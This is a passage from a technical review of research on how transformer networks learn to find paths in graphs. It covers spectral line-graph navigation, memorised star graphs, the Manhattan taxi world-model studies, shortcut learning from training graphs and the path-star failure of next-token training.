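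Networks with one layer failed, but those with two layers learned the task, even with a single attention head. The reported accuracy is 99.42%. This result is compatible with the limits on depth, because a ten-vertex graph has a diameter of at most 9, and two layers also covered a distance of 9 in the networks of Ye and colleagues, although those networks were given each vertex's neighbours directly.

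However, the network did not seem to search step by step. After it had learned to connect neighbouring vertices, its accuracy on longer paths of all lengths rose at the same time, whereas Maltoni and Ferrara's tree network solved short paths before long ones. Longer paths were not consistently harder. Most errors occurred when the graph had many paths only slightly longer than the shortest.

The attention patterns suggest that the network instead compares the edges at its current vertex with the edges at the goal. In the second layer, one head attends to the markers of edges that contain the current vertex, and another to the markers of edges that contain the goal. The comparison requires a vector for each edge that reflects where the edge lies in the graph, and the first layer must provide these vectors.

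### The line graph and its Laplacian

Graph theory has a standard way to produce such vectors. The line graph of a graph G has one vertex for each edge of G, and it joins two of them if the edges share a vertex in G. Take a graph of four vertices, a triangle with a tail:

```
    1 --- 3 --- 4
     \   /
       2
```

Its edges are 12, 13, 23 and 34, so the line graph has four vertices. It joins every pair except 12 and 34, which share no vertex.

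The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix

L = D − A

where A is the adjacency matrix and D holds each vertex's degree, its number of neighbours, on the diagonal. Cohen and colleagues use a normalised version, which has 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(deg i · deg j) for each pair of neighbours i and j, and 0 elsewhere. In the line graph above, 12 and 34 have degree 2, and 13 and 23 have degree 3. The normalised Laplacian is therefore

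| | 12 | 13 | 23 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 13 | −0.41 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| 23 | −0.41 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.41 |
| 34 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 1 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 1, 4/3 and 5/3. The eigenvector for 0 reflects only the degrees. Those with the next smallest eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph, so neighbours tend to get similar numbers. The first of them, the Fiedler vector, belongs here to eigenvalue 1:

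12: 0.71  13: 0  23: 0  34: −0.71

One eigenvector places the edges along a line, with 12 and 34 at opposite ends. Larger graphs may need several eigenvectors, each adding a coordinate to every edge.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it measures the distance from every edge at the current vertex to every edge at the goal, and follows the edge that comes closest. To get from 1 to 4 in the example, it compares edges 12 and 13 with 34, the only edge at the goal. The distances are 1.41 and 0.71, so it takes 13. At 3, it takes edge 34, which has distance 0, and reaches the goal. The algorithm has chosen the two-edge route over the three-edge route through 2 without following either in advance.

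### How well the network matches the algorithm

To compare the network with the algorithm, the team measured the distances between edges in the network's first-layer vectors and in the eigenvectors of the line graph. They used 10,000 test examples and first reduced the network's vectors to the few directions in which they varied most. The two sets of distances had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 for networks with one, two or four heads and 0.83 for the eight-head network, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the best values from a search over up to 20 directions and 20 eigenvectors.

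The vectors are also averages over 100 shufflings of each graph. Because of causal masking, the vectors for any single ordering match the eigenvectors less well, yet the network must answer from a single ordering. The evidence is correlational, because the team did not move an edge's vector to see whether the path changed.

The algorithm alone solved 99.32% of the test set, almost the same share as the network. The Fiedler vector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the team used more eigenvectors for the rest. If they kept adding eigenvectors until the algorithm found the correct path, the comparison favors the algorithm, because the network gets only one attempt. Even with similar accuracy, the two may also work differently.

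Cohen and colleagues expected networks with vectors shorter than 45 numbers to fail, because the Laplacian of the line graph has a row for every edge and ten vertices can have up to 45 edges. Networks with vectors of 64 or more numbers learned the task, but one with 32 did not. The smaller network succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges and failed when the maximum was 35. These results fit their account, but other methods that keep the whole edge list in one vector would have a similar limit. It is unclear why the network would need a number for every edge when four eigenvectors gave the best match. The paper also does not explain how a single layer computes even approximate eigenvectors, which depend on the whole graph.

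### Storing a graph as two tables

When the graph never changes, training can store it in the weights, most simply as a table. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied fixed directed graphs with 100 to 500 vertices. Each training example gives a start, a goal and a valid path between them, and the test uses new start-goal pairs.

Finding a path is easy with two tables, the adjacency matrix and a reachability matrix, which records which vertices can reach which others. A vertex k is a correct next step if an edge leads to it from the current vertex i and it can reach the goal t. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can store both tables if its vectors are about as long as the number of vertices. To find out what training stores, they analysed a simplified version that scores each candidate by

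score(k) = M(i, k) + V(t, k)

where M is a learned table for the current vertex and V one for the goal. Training keeps pushing an entry down if no training path supports it. M therefore ends up with the edges that occur in the training paths. V ends up with the vertices that lay on some training path to the goal, excluding the first vertex of each path.

These are not all the vertices from which the goal can be reached. In the two-branch graph, suppose that training included paths from 1 to 5 and from 5 to 9, but no path that ran through both. For goal 9, V then contains only 6, 7, 8 and 9. Vertex 1 has edges to both 2 and 10, but V has no entry for either of them with this goal. The model has to guess between them, or it may jump to a vertex such as 6, which has no edge from 1.

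Ordinary one-layer transformers showed the same pattern. Attention concentrated on the goal, and the part of the output that depends on the current vertex closely matched the adjacency matrix. In the other part, the entries for pairs that were reachable but never observed were almost as low as those for unreachable pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply when a path required joining segments from several training paths, and a model with six layers of six heads each did not solve the problem.

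Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. The next-token loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so they argue that inferring an unobserved connection would raise the loss. But their argument applies only to combinations of current vertex and goal that occur in training. For other combinations, the loss does not determine the model's answer, which depends on how the network stores what it has learned.

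### Memorising a star with thousands of branches

A network that stores the graph in a different form can join segments it has never seen together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, using a single large path-star graph with the same shape as Xu and colleagues' star graphs.

The network learns from two kinds of examples. In the first, it receives a vertex and must give one of its neighbours, and these examples cover every edge of the graph in both directions. In the second, it receives the leaf at the end of a branch and must give the whole path from the root to that leaf. The team used only some of the leaves for path examples and tested the network on the rest. If 9 were a test leaf in the two-branch graph, the network would have seen 1–2, 2–3 and so on up to 8–9 as separate pairs, and would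 have to answer that the path to 9 begins with 2.

Transformers solved this task for branches of 6 to 10 edges, as did Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention. In the hardest version, the team trained only on the first step after the root, so the rest of the path provided no training signal. With 75% of the leaves in training, the networks still predicted this step for unseen leaves on graphs of up to 50,000 vertices, with accuracy as high as 100%. On a graph of that size with ten-edge branches, a random guess would be right about one time in 5,000. When the prompt contains the graph instead, next-token training fails even on small stars.

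Under the usual account of memory in neural networks, this success is surprising. That account treats the weights as a lookup table and scores a pair of vertices u and v by

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) and Φ(v) are arbitrary, unrelated vectors and W adds up one term for every edge. To get from leaf 9 to the first step, the network would have to look up 8, then 7, and so on down to 2, which is seven lookups in one forward pass. Training supplies only the final answer. A network that performed six of the seven lookups correctly would do no better than one that performed none, so nothing would guide training towards the full chain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vertices' vectors so that only a table could form, and the networks indeed failed to learn the chain.

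They therefore propose that the network stores the edges in the vectors themselves:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

If the vectors of all vertices on a branch lie close together, vertex 9's vector is more similar to vertex 2's than to vertex 10's. The network then only has to choose the neighbour of the root whose vector best matches the leaf's, so the length of the branch hardly matters. In the trained networks, a leaf's vector was closer to that of the first vertex on its own branch than to those of the first vertices on other branches, even for branches whose paths the network had never seen.

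The mathematics is closely related to that of *Spectral Journey*. If A is the graph's adjacency matrix, each entry of Aˡ counts the l-step walks between two vertices, and as l grows, the leading eigenvectors of A increasingly dominate Aˡ. Vectors built mainly from these eigenvectors therefore reflect connections over many steps, even though the training data contained only single edges. The leading eigenvectors correspond roughly to the slowly varying eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, whereas *Spectral Journey* uses the Laplacian of the line graph.

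### Why does the network not settle for a table?

A table would fit the edges perfectly well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four reasons why a network might prefer geometry, and none of them was sufficient:

| Possible reason | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Training on whole paths produces it | The pattern also appeared after training on single edges alone |
| The network has no room for a table | On small graphs, the same networks stored all edges in a table when their vertex vectors were frozen |
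| Training finds a table more slowly | On small graphs, a table formed in 2 training steps and the geometry in about 100 |
| A table takes up more space | On sparse graphs such as stars, a table needs at most twice as much |

A much simpler network, consisting only of one vector per vertex, developed an even cleaner geometry. Each vector had 100 numbers, more than enough to store every eigenvector of the small test graphs, but the network kept only a few leading ones. The team has a partial explanation for this. It doesn't show why a deeper network replaces a table that already works, because the simpler network can't form an ordinary table. That question remains open.

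The experiment also uses a graph unusually well suited to this method. Every vertex except the root lies on a single branch, so closeness is enough to identify the right branch. Closeness doesn't indicate direction, so in a graph with one-way edges, the vertex behind may be just as close as the vertex ahead. On the large stars, the method depended on training with every edge in both directions. The team also reports success on some harder trees, but not on general graphs.

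In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a network such storage requires on graphs without a convenient shape. In their task, each of N vertices has R labelled edges, such as "mother of" and "wife of", which lead to random vertices, and a query consists of a starting vertex and k labels to follow. For a single step, vectors whose length grows as R · log N are enough. Each vector holds its vertex's R answers on top of one another, and a small block of the network picks out the one for the label in the query. For k steps in one pass, their constructions need either a feed-forward block whose width grows as N · R or vectors whose length grows as Rᵏ. With two labels and ten steps, Rᵏ is 1,024. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the network can't avoid this growth entirely. If the network writes out the intermediate vertices,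 a single layer with short vectors is enough.

A path-star graph avoids the explosion because each vertex has only one predecessor. The success on very large stars is therefore little evidence of how far the method would reach on a graph where each vertex has more than one.

The contrast with *ALPINE* has several possible causes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that its networks failed because they learned only from paths and did not memorise the edges separately. However, a small *ALPINE* experiment with ten vertices included every edge as a path of its own, and the model still did not infer unobserved connections. That model had fixed, unrelated vertex vectors, so it could only learn a table. The full networks had learned vectors, but they trained on directed edges in one direction only. Testing both kinds of training on the same graph would show which difference matters.

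### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Manhattan's streets make a harder test because they form a graph with loops and dead ends, where a network can misidentify its position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents the city as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then the compass direction of every move, such as N or SW. It omits the intersections along the way, so the model has to infer them. The team trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. The largest models had 1.5 billion weights.

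The models did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between unseen pairs were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases. Nearly all of their predicted next moves were legal, but that test is easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each a thousand disks high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

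They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they must allow the same continuations. On this test, where a perfect map would score 1, the model trained on random walks scored 0.50, the one trained on shortest paths 0.10, and the one trained on altered shortest paths 0.05.

The team then tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. Their algorithm matched the real streets whenever the routes allowed it, but the resulting map still had streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. The team also took correct routes and changed moves at random, at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not simply random.

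Detours had the clearest practical effect. At each move, the researchers replaced the model's choice, with a fixed probability, by a random legal move. They made sure that the model could still reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
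| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to an incoherent map, but the table is also consistent with another cause. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so after a detour the first two models face a sequence of moves unlike any in their training. Random walks contain many such sequences.

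### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann and colleagues replied in September 2026 by examining the 1.5-billion-weight random-walk model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal vectors with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, they removed the vector for the taxi's position and added the vector for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then made the move that leads to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit. The streets were harder to recover. When they inserted an intersection and gave the model a move, the model's response was strongest for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

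The model chooses among legal moves by direction. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in its vectors that acts as a compass, giving the bearing from the taxi to the destination with a median error of 18 degrees. When they fixed the compass on a chosen direction, the taxi drove that way for the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Steering by bearing is a form of navigation by distance in a learned space, constrained by the local streets, and it does not require the model to plan the whole route first.

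The errors arise because the model stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 of its 1,600 dimensions, which makes their vectors overlap. When the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and the signal for an overlapping intersection can become stronger. The model then picks a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. These errors are less common than one might expect because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. The vectors group more strongly by legal moves than by location on the map.

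The researchers tested this explanation by reinforcing the correct position after every move. The share of generated rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harsher detour test, which forces the least likely legal move three times out of four, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The model therefore fails partly because it misidentifies its position on a good map. But many failures remain after the correction, and a user who sees only the routes still can't rely on them.

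The 2024 verdict holds up better for the models trained on shortest paths. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on true shortest paths and 17% in the one trained on altered ones. Although neither model had learned the streets well, both had learned which way to head, with a median error of about 25 degrees.

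## When training data produce search and when they produce shortcuts

In the taxi experiments, the same architecture formed a good map of Manhattan when trained on random walks and a poor one when trained on shortest paths. Training data can also determine whether a network learns to search at all. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The transformers solved nearly every new random graph but almost no pair of separate chains. They also failed on two separate ten-vertex cliques, which are groups in which every vertex is a neighbour of every other.

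Two layers were enough to handle the chains, and the cliques need no search, because any two connected vertices in them are neighbours and the correct output is a copy of the input matrix. A lack of examples probably didn't cause the failure. The networks trained on a billion graphs, each used only once. About 10⁵⁷ graphs are possible with 20 labelled vertices, so the networks couldn't have passed the first test by memorising.

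### Counting neighbours instead of following edges

In these random graphs, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 0.08, independently of the others. An average vertex therefore has about 1.5 neighbours, and one vertex in five has none. Vertices with several neighbours tend to belong to the same large piece of the graph. If two vertices both have many neighbours, one can often guess correctly that they are connected without following any edges.

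On two cliques this rule links all 20 vertices to one another, since each has nine neighbours. The rule also fails on two chains. Every inner vertex has two neighbours, so a rule that only counts neighbours gives the same answer for two inner vertices whether they are in the same chain or in different chains, and that answer is wrong in one of the two cases.

Counting alone wouldn't get nearly every random graph completely right either. According to Ye and colleagues, the trained networks combine real search with the shortcut, and the combination happens to work on typical random graphs.

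### Two parts in each layer's weights

To separate the two, the team analysed the simplified network that appends each layer's result to the vectors. Each layer compares pairs of vertices by means of a weight matrix W, which consists of square blocks with one row and one column per vertex. The numbering of the vertices is arbitrary, so the right answer doesn't depend on it. If no layer's computation depends on it either, each block can contain only two different values, one along the diagonal and one everywhere else:

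block = a · I + b · J

Here I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. In the first layer, the block that compares two vertices' lists of neighbours gives the pair the score

score(i, j) = a · (vertices on both lists) + b · (length of i's list) · (length of j's list)

Each vertex also appears on its own list. The first term is positive only if the two lists overlap. Applying this term at every layer gives the procedure that triples the known distance each time. The second term only multiplies counts, regardless of where the edges lead.

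The lists of two inner vertices from different chains have no vertex in common, so the first term is zero. Each list has three entries, so the second term is 9b. For two vertices in different cliques, the second term is 100b. Ye and colleagues prove that a network without negative weights can reach its full capacity of 3ᴸ, the largest diameter that L layers can handle, only if the b part is missing.

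Networks with one, two and three layers, trained from random weights, all learned a W close to a combination of the two parts without being forced into that form.

### What a training graph rewards

The network's score z for a pair becomes a probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz) that the two vertices are connected, where α is a positive constant, and training penalises wrong probabilities. For a single graph, the effect on the loss of raising b slightly is proportional to

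Σ D (unconnected pairs) − Σ D · (1 − φ)/φ (connected pairs)

where D is the amount by which the pair's score rises with b, which is never negative. If the total is positive, training lowers b, and if it is negative, training raises it. The factor (1 − φ)/φ gives weight to connected pairs that the network misses. It is 9 when the network gives such a pair a probability of 0.1, and about 0.01 when it gives 0.99.

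Early in training the network underrates nearly all connected pairs, so the second sum dominates and b grows along with a. In an experiment with a one-layer network and eight-vertex graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. It ends when the network has learned the easy pairs, and after that the outcome depends on the training graphs.

If a graph has several pieces, each with a diameter within the network's capacity, the a part can find every connection. The second sum then shrinks towards zero while the first still includes every false link between pieces, so such graphs push b down. If a graph is a single piece with a diameter beyond the capacity, it has no unconnected pairs and the first sum is empty. The a part gives the most distant pairs a score of zero however large a becomes, and only b can raise that score. Such graphs push b up, and if there are enough of them the network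 keeps the shortcut.

This explanation doesn't fit the 20-vertex experiment neatly. On average, about four of the 20 vertices have no neighbours, so hardly any of these random graphs are connected. Most of the graphs that exceeded the capacity must also have contained unconnected pairs, and these graphs pushed b in both directions. Under the formula, the distant pairs can still have the larger effect, because their factor becomes very large when the network gives them almost no chance of being connected. But the theorem covers only connected graphs, so the evidence that long graphs caused the failure comes mainly from the team's experiments with different training sets.

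### Training only on graphs within capacity

The remedy is therefore to leave out every training graph whose diameter exceeds 3ᴸ. When Ye and colleagues repeated the one-layer experiment with this restriction, the a part accounted for nearly all of the weight matrix's squared size, and the b part no longer grew early in training.

Leaving too many large-diameter graphs out of the training set hurts performance. One experiment varied the largest training diameter for one-layer networks, which have a capacity of 3, and tested them on pairs of separate chains. Networks trained on diameters up to 2 learned chains of length 2 but failed on chains of length 3. Those trained on diameters up to 4 struggled with both lengths. Training on diameters up to 3 gave the best results overall.

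Ye and colleagues attribute the first group's failure to transformers' general difficulty with inputs longer than those in training. The network's structure suggests a more specific reason. On graphs of diameter 2, a single layer can find every connection by joining two steps, so nothing in training rewards weights that join three.

The restriction doesn't have to be perfect. With a small share of longer graphs mixed back in, the network still solved every pair of chains, as long as the *a* part made up more than roughly 90% of the weight matrix. The theory rules this out for networks without negative weights, because any positive *b* then links vertices in different pieces, but the trained networks could use negative weights. The experiments don't give a general formula for how many long graphs a network can tolerate.

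The remedy also worked on standard two-layer transformers. When the model from the original experiment was trained only on 20-vertex random graphs with diameters up to 9, it now solved the two chains and did better on the two cliques. The improvement on the cliques is the strongest support for the explanation, because cliques contain no long distances that the new training set could have taught the model to handle. Instead, the new training set made it less useful for the network to link vertices by their number of neighbours.

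The remedy makes a network reliable within its capacity but does not extend that capacity. It also requires knowing the capacity exactly, because knowing only that reach grows exponentially with depth is not enough to decide whether to remove graphs with a diameter of 8 or of 12.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs about training cover the simplified network on random graphs, some of which must be disconnected. They assume that no weight is negative and that every layer already has the two-part form. They also assume that training uses the average over all possible graphs instead of a sample, and that it penalizes large weights.

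With these assumptions, Ye and colleagues prove that training approaches points where no small permitted change lowers the loss, though it may keep moving between several such points. The b part is zero at all of them if the penalty for false links outweighs the reward for correct ones. The theorem assumes this condition and doesn't prove that it holds for any particular set of graphs. For graphs beyond capacity, the result shows only that they push b up from zero, so a shortcut will begin to form, but it doesn't show how large the shortcut will become.

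Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, obtain an exact answer for an even simpler network, a single attention block that runs K times in a row during training. They don't assume that the weights keep a two-part form during training, but prove it for suitable starting weights. Everything that matters about the trained block then comes down to one number:

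γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1))

Here δ is the error that remains after K loops even if the block spreads information along the edges perfectly, and κ is the average number of pieces per training graph, minus one. If δ is zero, γ is 1 and the block only follows edges. If δ is above zero, γ falls below 1 and the block mixes in a uniform signal that links every vertex to every other. More pieces per graph bring γ back towards 1, just as graphs in several pieces suppress the b part in Ye and colleagues' work.

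A slight bias of this kind can be harmless during training but cause failures when the block runs for more loops. After t loops, the part of the output that depends on the graph has the weight γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2). If γ were 0.999, that weight would be 99% after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight. Yang and colleagues observed the consequence in a block trained with three loops on chains of four vertices. On chains of 16 vertices, it found all the connections and no false ones only after exactly six loops. With fewer loops, information didn't travel far enough, and with more, the block created false links.

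### Three ways to generate a search puzzle

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues found a different fault with random graphs: they are too easy. They compared three ways of generating puzzles like the two-branch graph by training a six-layer network on each.

The first generator, called naive, arranges between 3 and 41 vertices in a line and gives each vertex after the first up to four parents, chosen at random from the vertices to its left. The target number of parents is one with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. Since all edges point to the right, the graph has no cycles. The generator then shuffles the vertex numbers, picks a start and a goal at random, and tries again if no path joins them.

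Long lookaheads are rare in these graphs. A lookahead of 5 requires a path to the goal and a wrong branch from the same start, each at least five edges long. Choosing parents at random spreads the vertices over many short branches, and a randomly chosen start often has few vertices after it. In a sample of ten million graphs with 41 vertices, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and larger values were exponentially rarer. Values above 6 are possible but, in the paper's words, "astronomically unlikely". Without the limit of four parents per vertex, the graphs would be denser and the lookaheads even shorter.

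The star distribution produces the star graphs that Xu and colleagues later used. The number of branches and their length are drawn uniformly, so long lookaheads are common. However, the start is always the only vertex without an incoming edge. Every other vertex has exactly one, so a search back from the goal never has to choose between parents.

The balanced distribution is designed to make such regularities useless. To build a puzzle with lookahead L, the generator goes through these steps:

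1. It draws a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. It adds one or more wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges at the start. With L = 8 and one wrong branch of eight edges, this gives the two-branch graph.
3. It adds a chain that leads into the start, which may have no edges, so that the start is not always the first vertex.
4. It connects the remaining vertices to the graph at random, each with up to three parents and up to three children. Vertices that already have many edges are more likely to receive new ones, so a few of them end up with very many.
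5. It shuffles the vertex numbers.

The training set contains every lookahead equally often. The fourth step also removes a regularity that a network could exploit, namely that all vertices have few neighbours.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) removes clues in another way. Each puzzle consists of a random tree with 20 vertices and an exact copy of it with different vertex numbers. The network receives the root of the first tree and two candidate vertices, one in that tree and its counterpart in the copy, and must decide which one the root can reach. Both candidates are equally far from their own root and have the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, so a rule based on these distances or edge counts is right exactly half the time.

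### How each network did on the others' graphs

Saparov and colleagues tested each network on new graphs from all three distributions. The network trained on naive graphs did poorly on longer lookaheads, even some that occurred in its training data, such as 5. Its 883 million training examples did not help, because very few were that hard. A rule that looks two or three steps ahead solves nearly the whole training set.

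The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naive ones. One plausible reason is that vertices in naive graphs can have up to four parents, which never happens in a star. Only the network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph.

Balanced training doesn't by itself produce a search that works at any length. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 solved balanced graphs only up to lookahead 14. Because it solved those graphs, it can't have relied on a shortcut that works only on easy ones.

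### Too few hard graphs or too many?

The two diagnoses are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. Saparov and colleagues blame a lack of hard examples, and Ye and colleagues blame an excess of them. In the first case, six layers of path merging can cover up to 32 edges, so the network could handle every lookahead in the balanced set, up to 20, and adding harder puzzles could only help. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, two layers could cover a distance of 9, but some of the random graphs were longer than that, and the network could not learn to follow edges from examples of that length.

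In both sets of results, networks trained only on easier puzzles also failed on harder ones that their depth could handle. Networks that saw only diameters up to 2 failed at 3, although one layer is enough for diameter 3. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at 15, although six layers are enough for 20. Both results suggest training on puzzles up to the limit set by the network's depth, with few or none beyond it.

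Balanced graphs make the obvious shortcuts give wrong answers, whereas restricting the diameter leaves the number of neighbours about as informative as before but removes the cases in which the network can lower its loss only by counting neighbours. Balancing the graphs requires someone to think of the shortcuts in advance. Setting a diameter limit requires knowing the network's capacity, which is known exactly only for the simplified network. Saparov and colleagues' network had learned to merge less than it could, so its practical limit may be lower than 32.

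The comparison is also uneven because one network chooses the next vertex in a directed graph, given as an edge list, while the other decides which pairs of vertices in an undirected graph are connected. Training a three-layer version of the first network on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20 would test both explanations at once. Three layers of path merging cover only four edges from each vertex. If Ye and colleagues' explanation holds for this task too, the network should do worse at short lookaheads than a three-layer network trained only on graphs it can solve.

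## Why next-token training can miss the first step of a path

Both the training graphs and what a network has to predict about each one affect whether it learns to search. Language models learn by predicting each token of an answer in turn. On one very simple puzzle, this standard method teaches a network every step of the path except the first.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The graph is a star with arms of equal length, like the two-branch graph, and the goal is the last vertex of one arm. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the network has to write the whole path. Every training and test graph in an experiment has the same number of arms and the same arm length, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain a failure. Saparov and colleagues' star distribution, by contrast, mixes sizes.

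### One hard prediction among eight

During training, the network makes each prediction with the correct earlier tokens in front of it, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. On the two-branch graph, it makes most of the path easy to predict:

| Vertex to predict | Path so far, as supplied | How to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | edges lead from 1 to both 2 and 10, so the goal must decide |
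| 3 | 1, 2 | copy the end of the edge 2→3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | copy the end of the edge 3→4 |
| 5 to 9 | everything up to the vertex before | copy the end of the one edge that leaves it |

A network that gives all 17 vertices equal probability has a total loss of 8 · ln 17 ≈ 22.7 on these eight predictions. If it copies seven of them and guesses evenly between vertices 2 and 10 for the other, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Copying so removes 97% of the loss before the network has learned anything about which arm leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

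The remaining signal comes from a single token. As with the star memorised in weights, it does not reward getting only some of the seven lookups from 9 back to 2 right. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this to a blind search. If there are ten possible operations for each lookup, such as returning the token one, two or three places before the current vertex in the edge list, seven lookups allow ten million combinations, and only one works. Bachmann and Nagarajan state a proposition that learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in the number of steps.

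The proposition assumes that the steps are separate problems. On a star, all seven lookups are the same operation, so a network that tends to reuse one operation would have only ten candidates to search. The paper notes this exception. The evidence that networks fail on stars is therefore mainly experimental.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 large, which OpenAI had pretrained on ordinary text. Each experiment used 200,000 examples with vertex numbers drawn from 100 values. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 large solved. Arm lengths count vertices, including the start vertex.

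| Star | Random arm | Standard training | First step only | Earlier path tokens withheld | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, all three models did no better than picking an arm at random, although they could fit their training examples on stars with up to ten arms. To test for copying, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step and let the model continue. On stars with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 95% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. Errors did not build up along the way. Given the correct first step, the small transformer completed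 arms as long as 40 vertices with high accuracy.

In the third column of results, GPT-2 large still guessed the first step when trained to predict only that step. This rules out the explanation that copying draws the network into a bad solution, since removing the rest of the path from training would then have helped. Copying therefore hurts by using up the supervision from the rest of the path, and the first step is hard to learn by itself.

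The researchers next replaced the earlier path tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the network had to predict every vertex from the graph and the question alone. It learned the vertices nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start, as expected if each vertex helped it find the one before. The result is less general than it appears in the table. Of the two models trained from scratch, only the small transformer succeeded, and only on the smallest star. In the cases marked 0.0, GPT-2 large could not even fit the training data.

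Writing the path from the goal to the start worked best. Each vertex then has only one possible predecessor, so copying gives the right answer at every step. All three models solved at least 96% of cases on stars with up to ten arms. This agrees with Maltoni and Ferrara's result on trees and shows that the networks can learn the backward lookup when training supervises each step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that next-token training, not the transformer architecture, causes the failure, since Mamba failed in the same way. They conjecture that the problem also affects story-writing, where a writer must plan a plot twist before writing the events that lead up to it. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

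### Changing the edge order and the architecture

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with small networks trained on two million graphs, then changed one part of the setup after another. He ran each experiment 11 times with different random starting weights and counted a run as successful if the network wrote at least 95% of paths correctly. All stars had arms of five vertices.

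| Network | Edge list | Question | Successful runs with 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | fully shuffled | after the graph | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0% |
| GPT-style | arms kept whole | after the graph | 100 / 36 / 9 / 9% |
| GPT-style | arms kept whole | before the graph | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% |
| GPT-style | fully shuffled | before the graph | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Encoder-decoder, with paired goals | fully shuffled | in the unmasked part | 9 / 27 / 0 / 0% |
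| Larger encoder-only, with paired goals | fully shuffled | before the graph | 100 / 100 / 91 / 100% |

The successes with whole arms are weak evidence of search. If the edges of an arm stay together and in order, its first vertex is always the same number of tokens before its last, so the network can find the goal in the list and count back to the first vertex. In later work, Frydenlund himself calls this a trivial solution. Still, the comparison shows that causal masking makes the position of the question matter.

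To reduce overfitting, Frydenlund added a copy of each training graph with a different goal. Without these copies, a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals, because two arms and 100 vertex numbers allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ possible puzzles. The network can then fit the first step through accidental patterns in the vertex numbers. The copies force it to use the goal to tell the two examples apart. They reduced overfitting in the GPT-style network, but it still didn't learn to solve shuffled stars.

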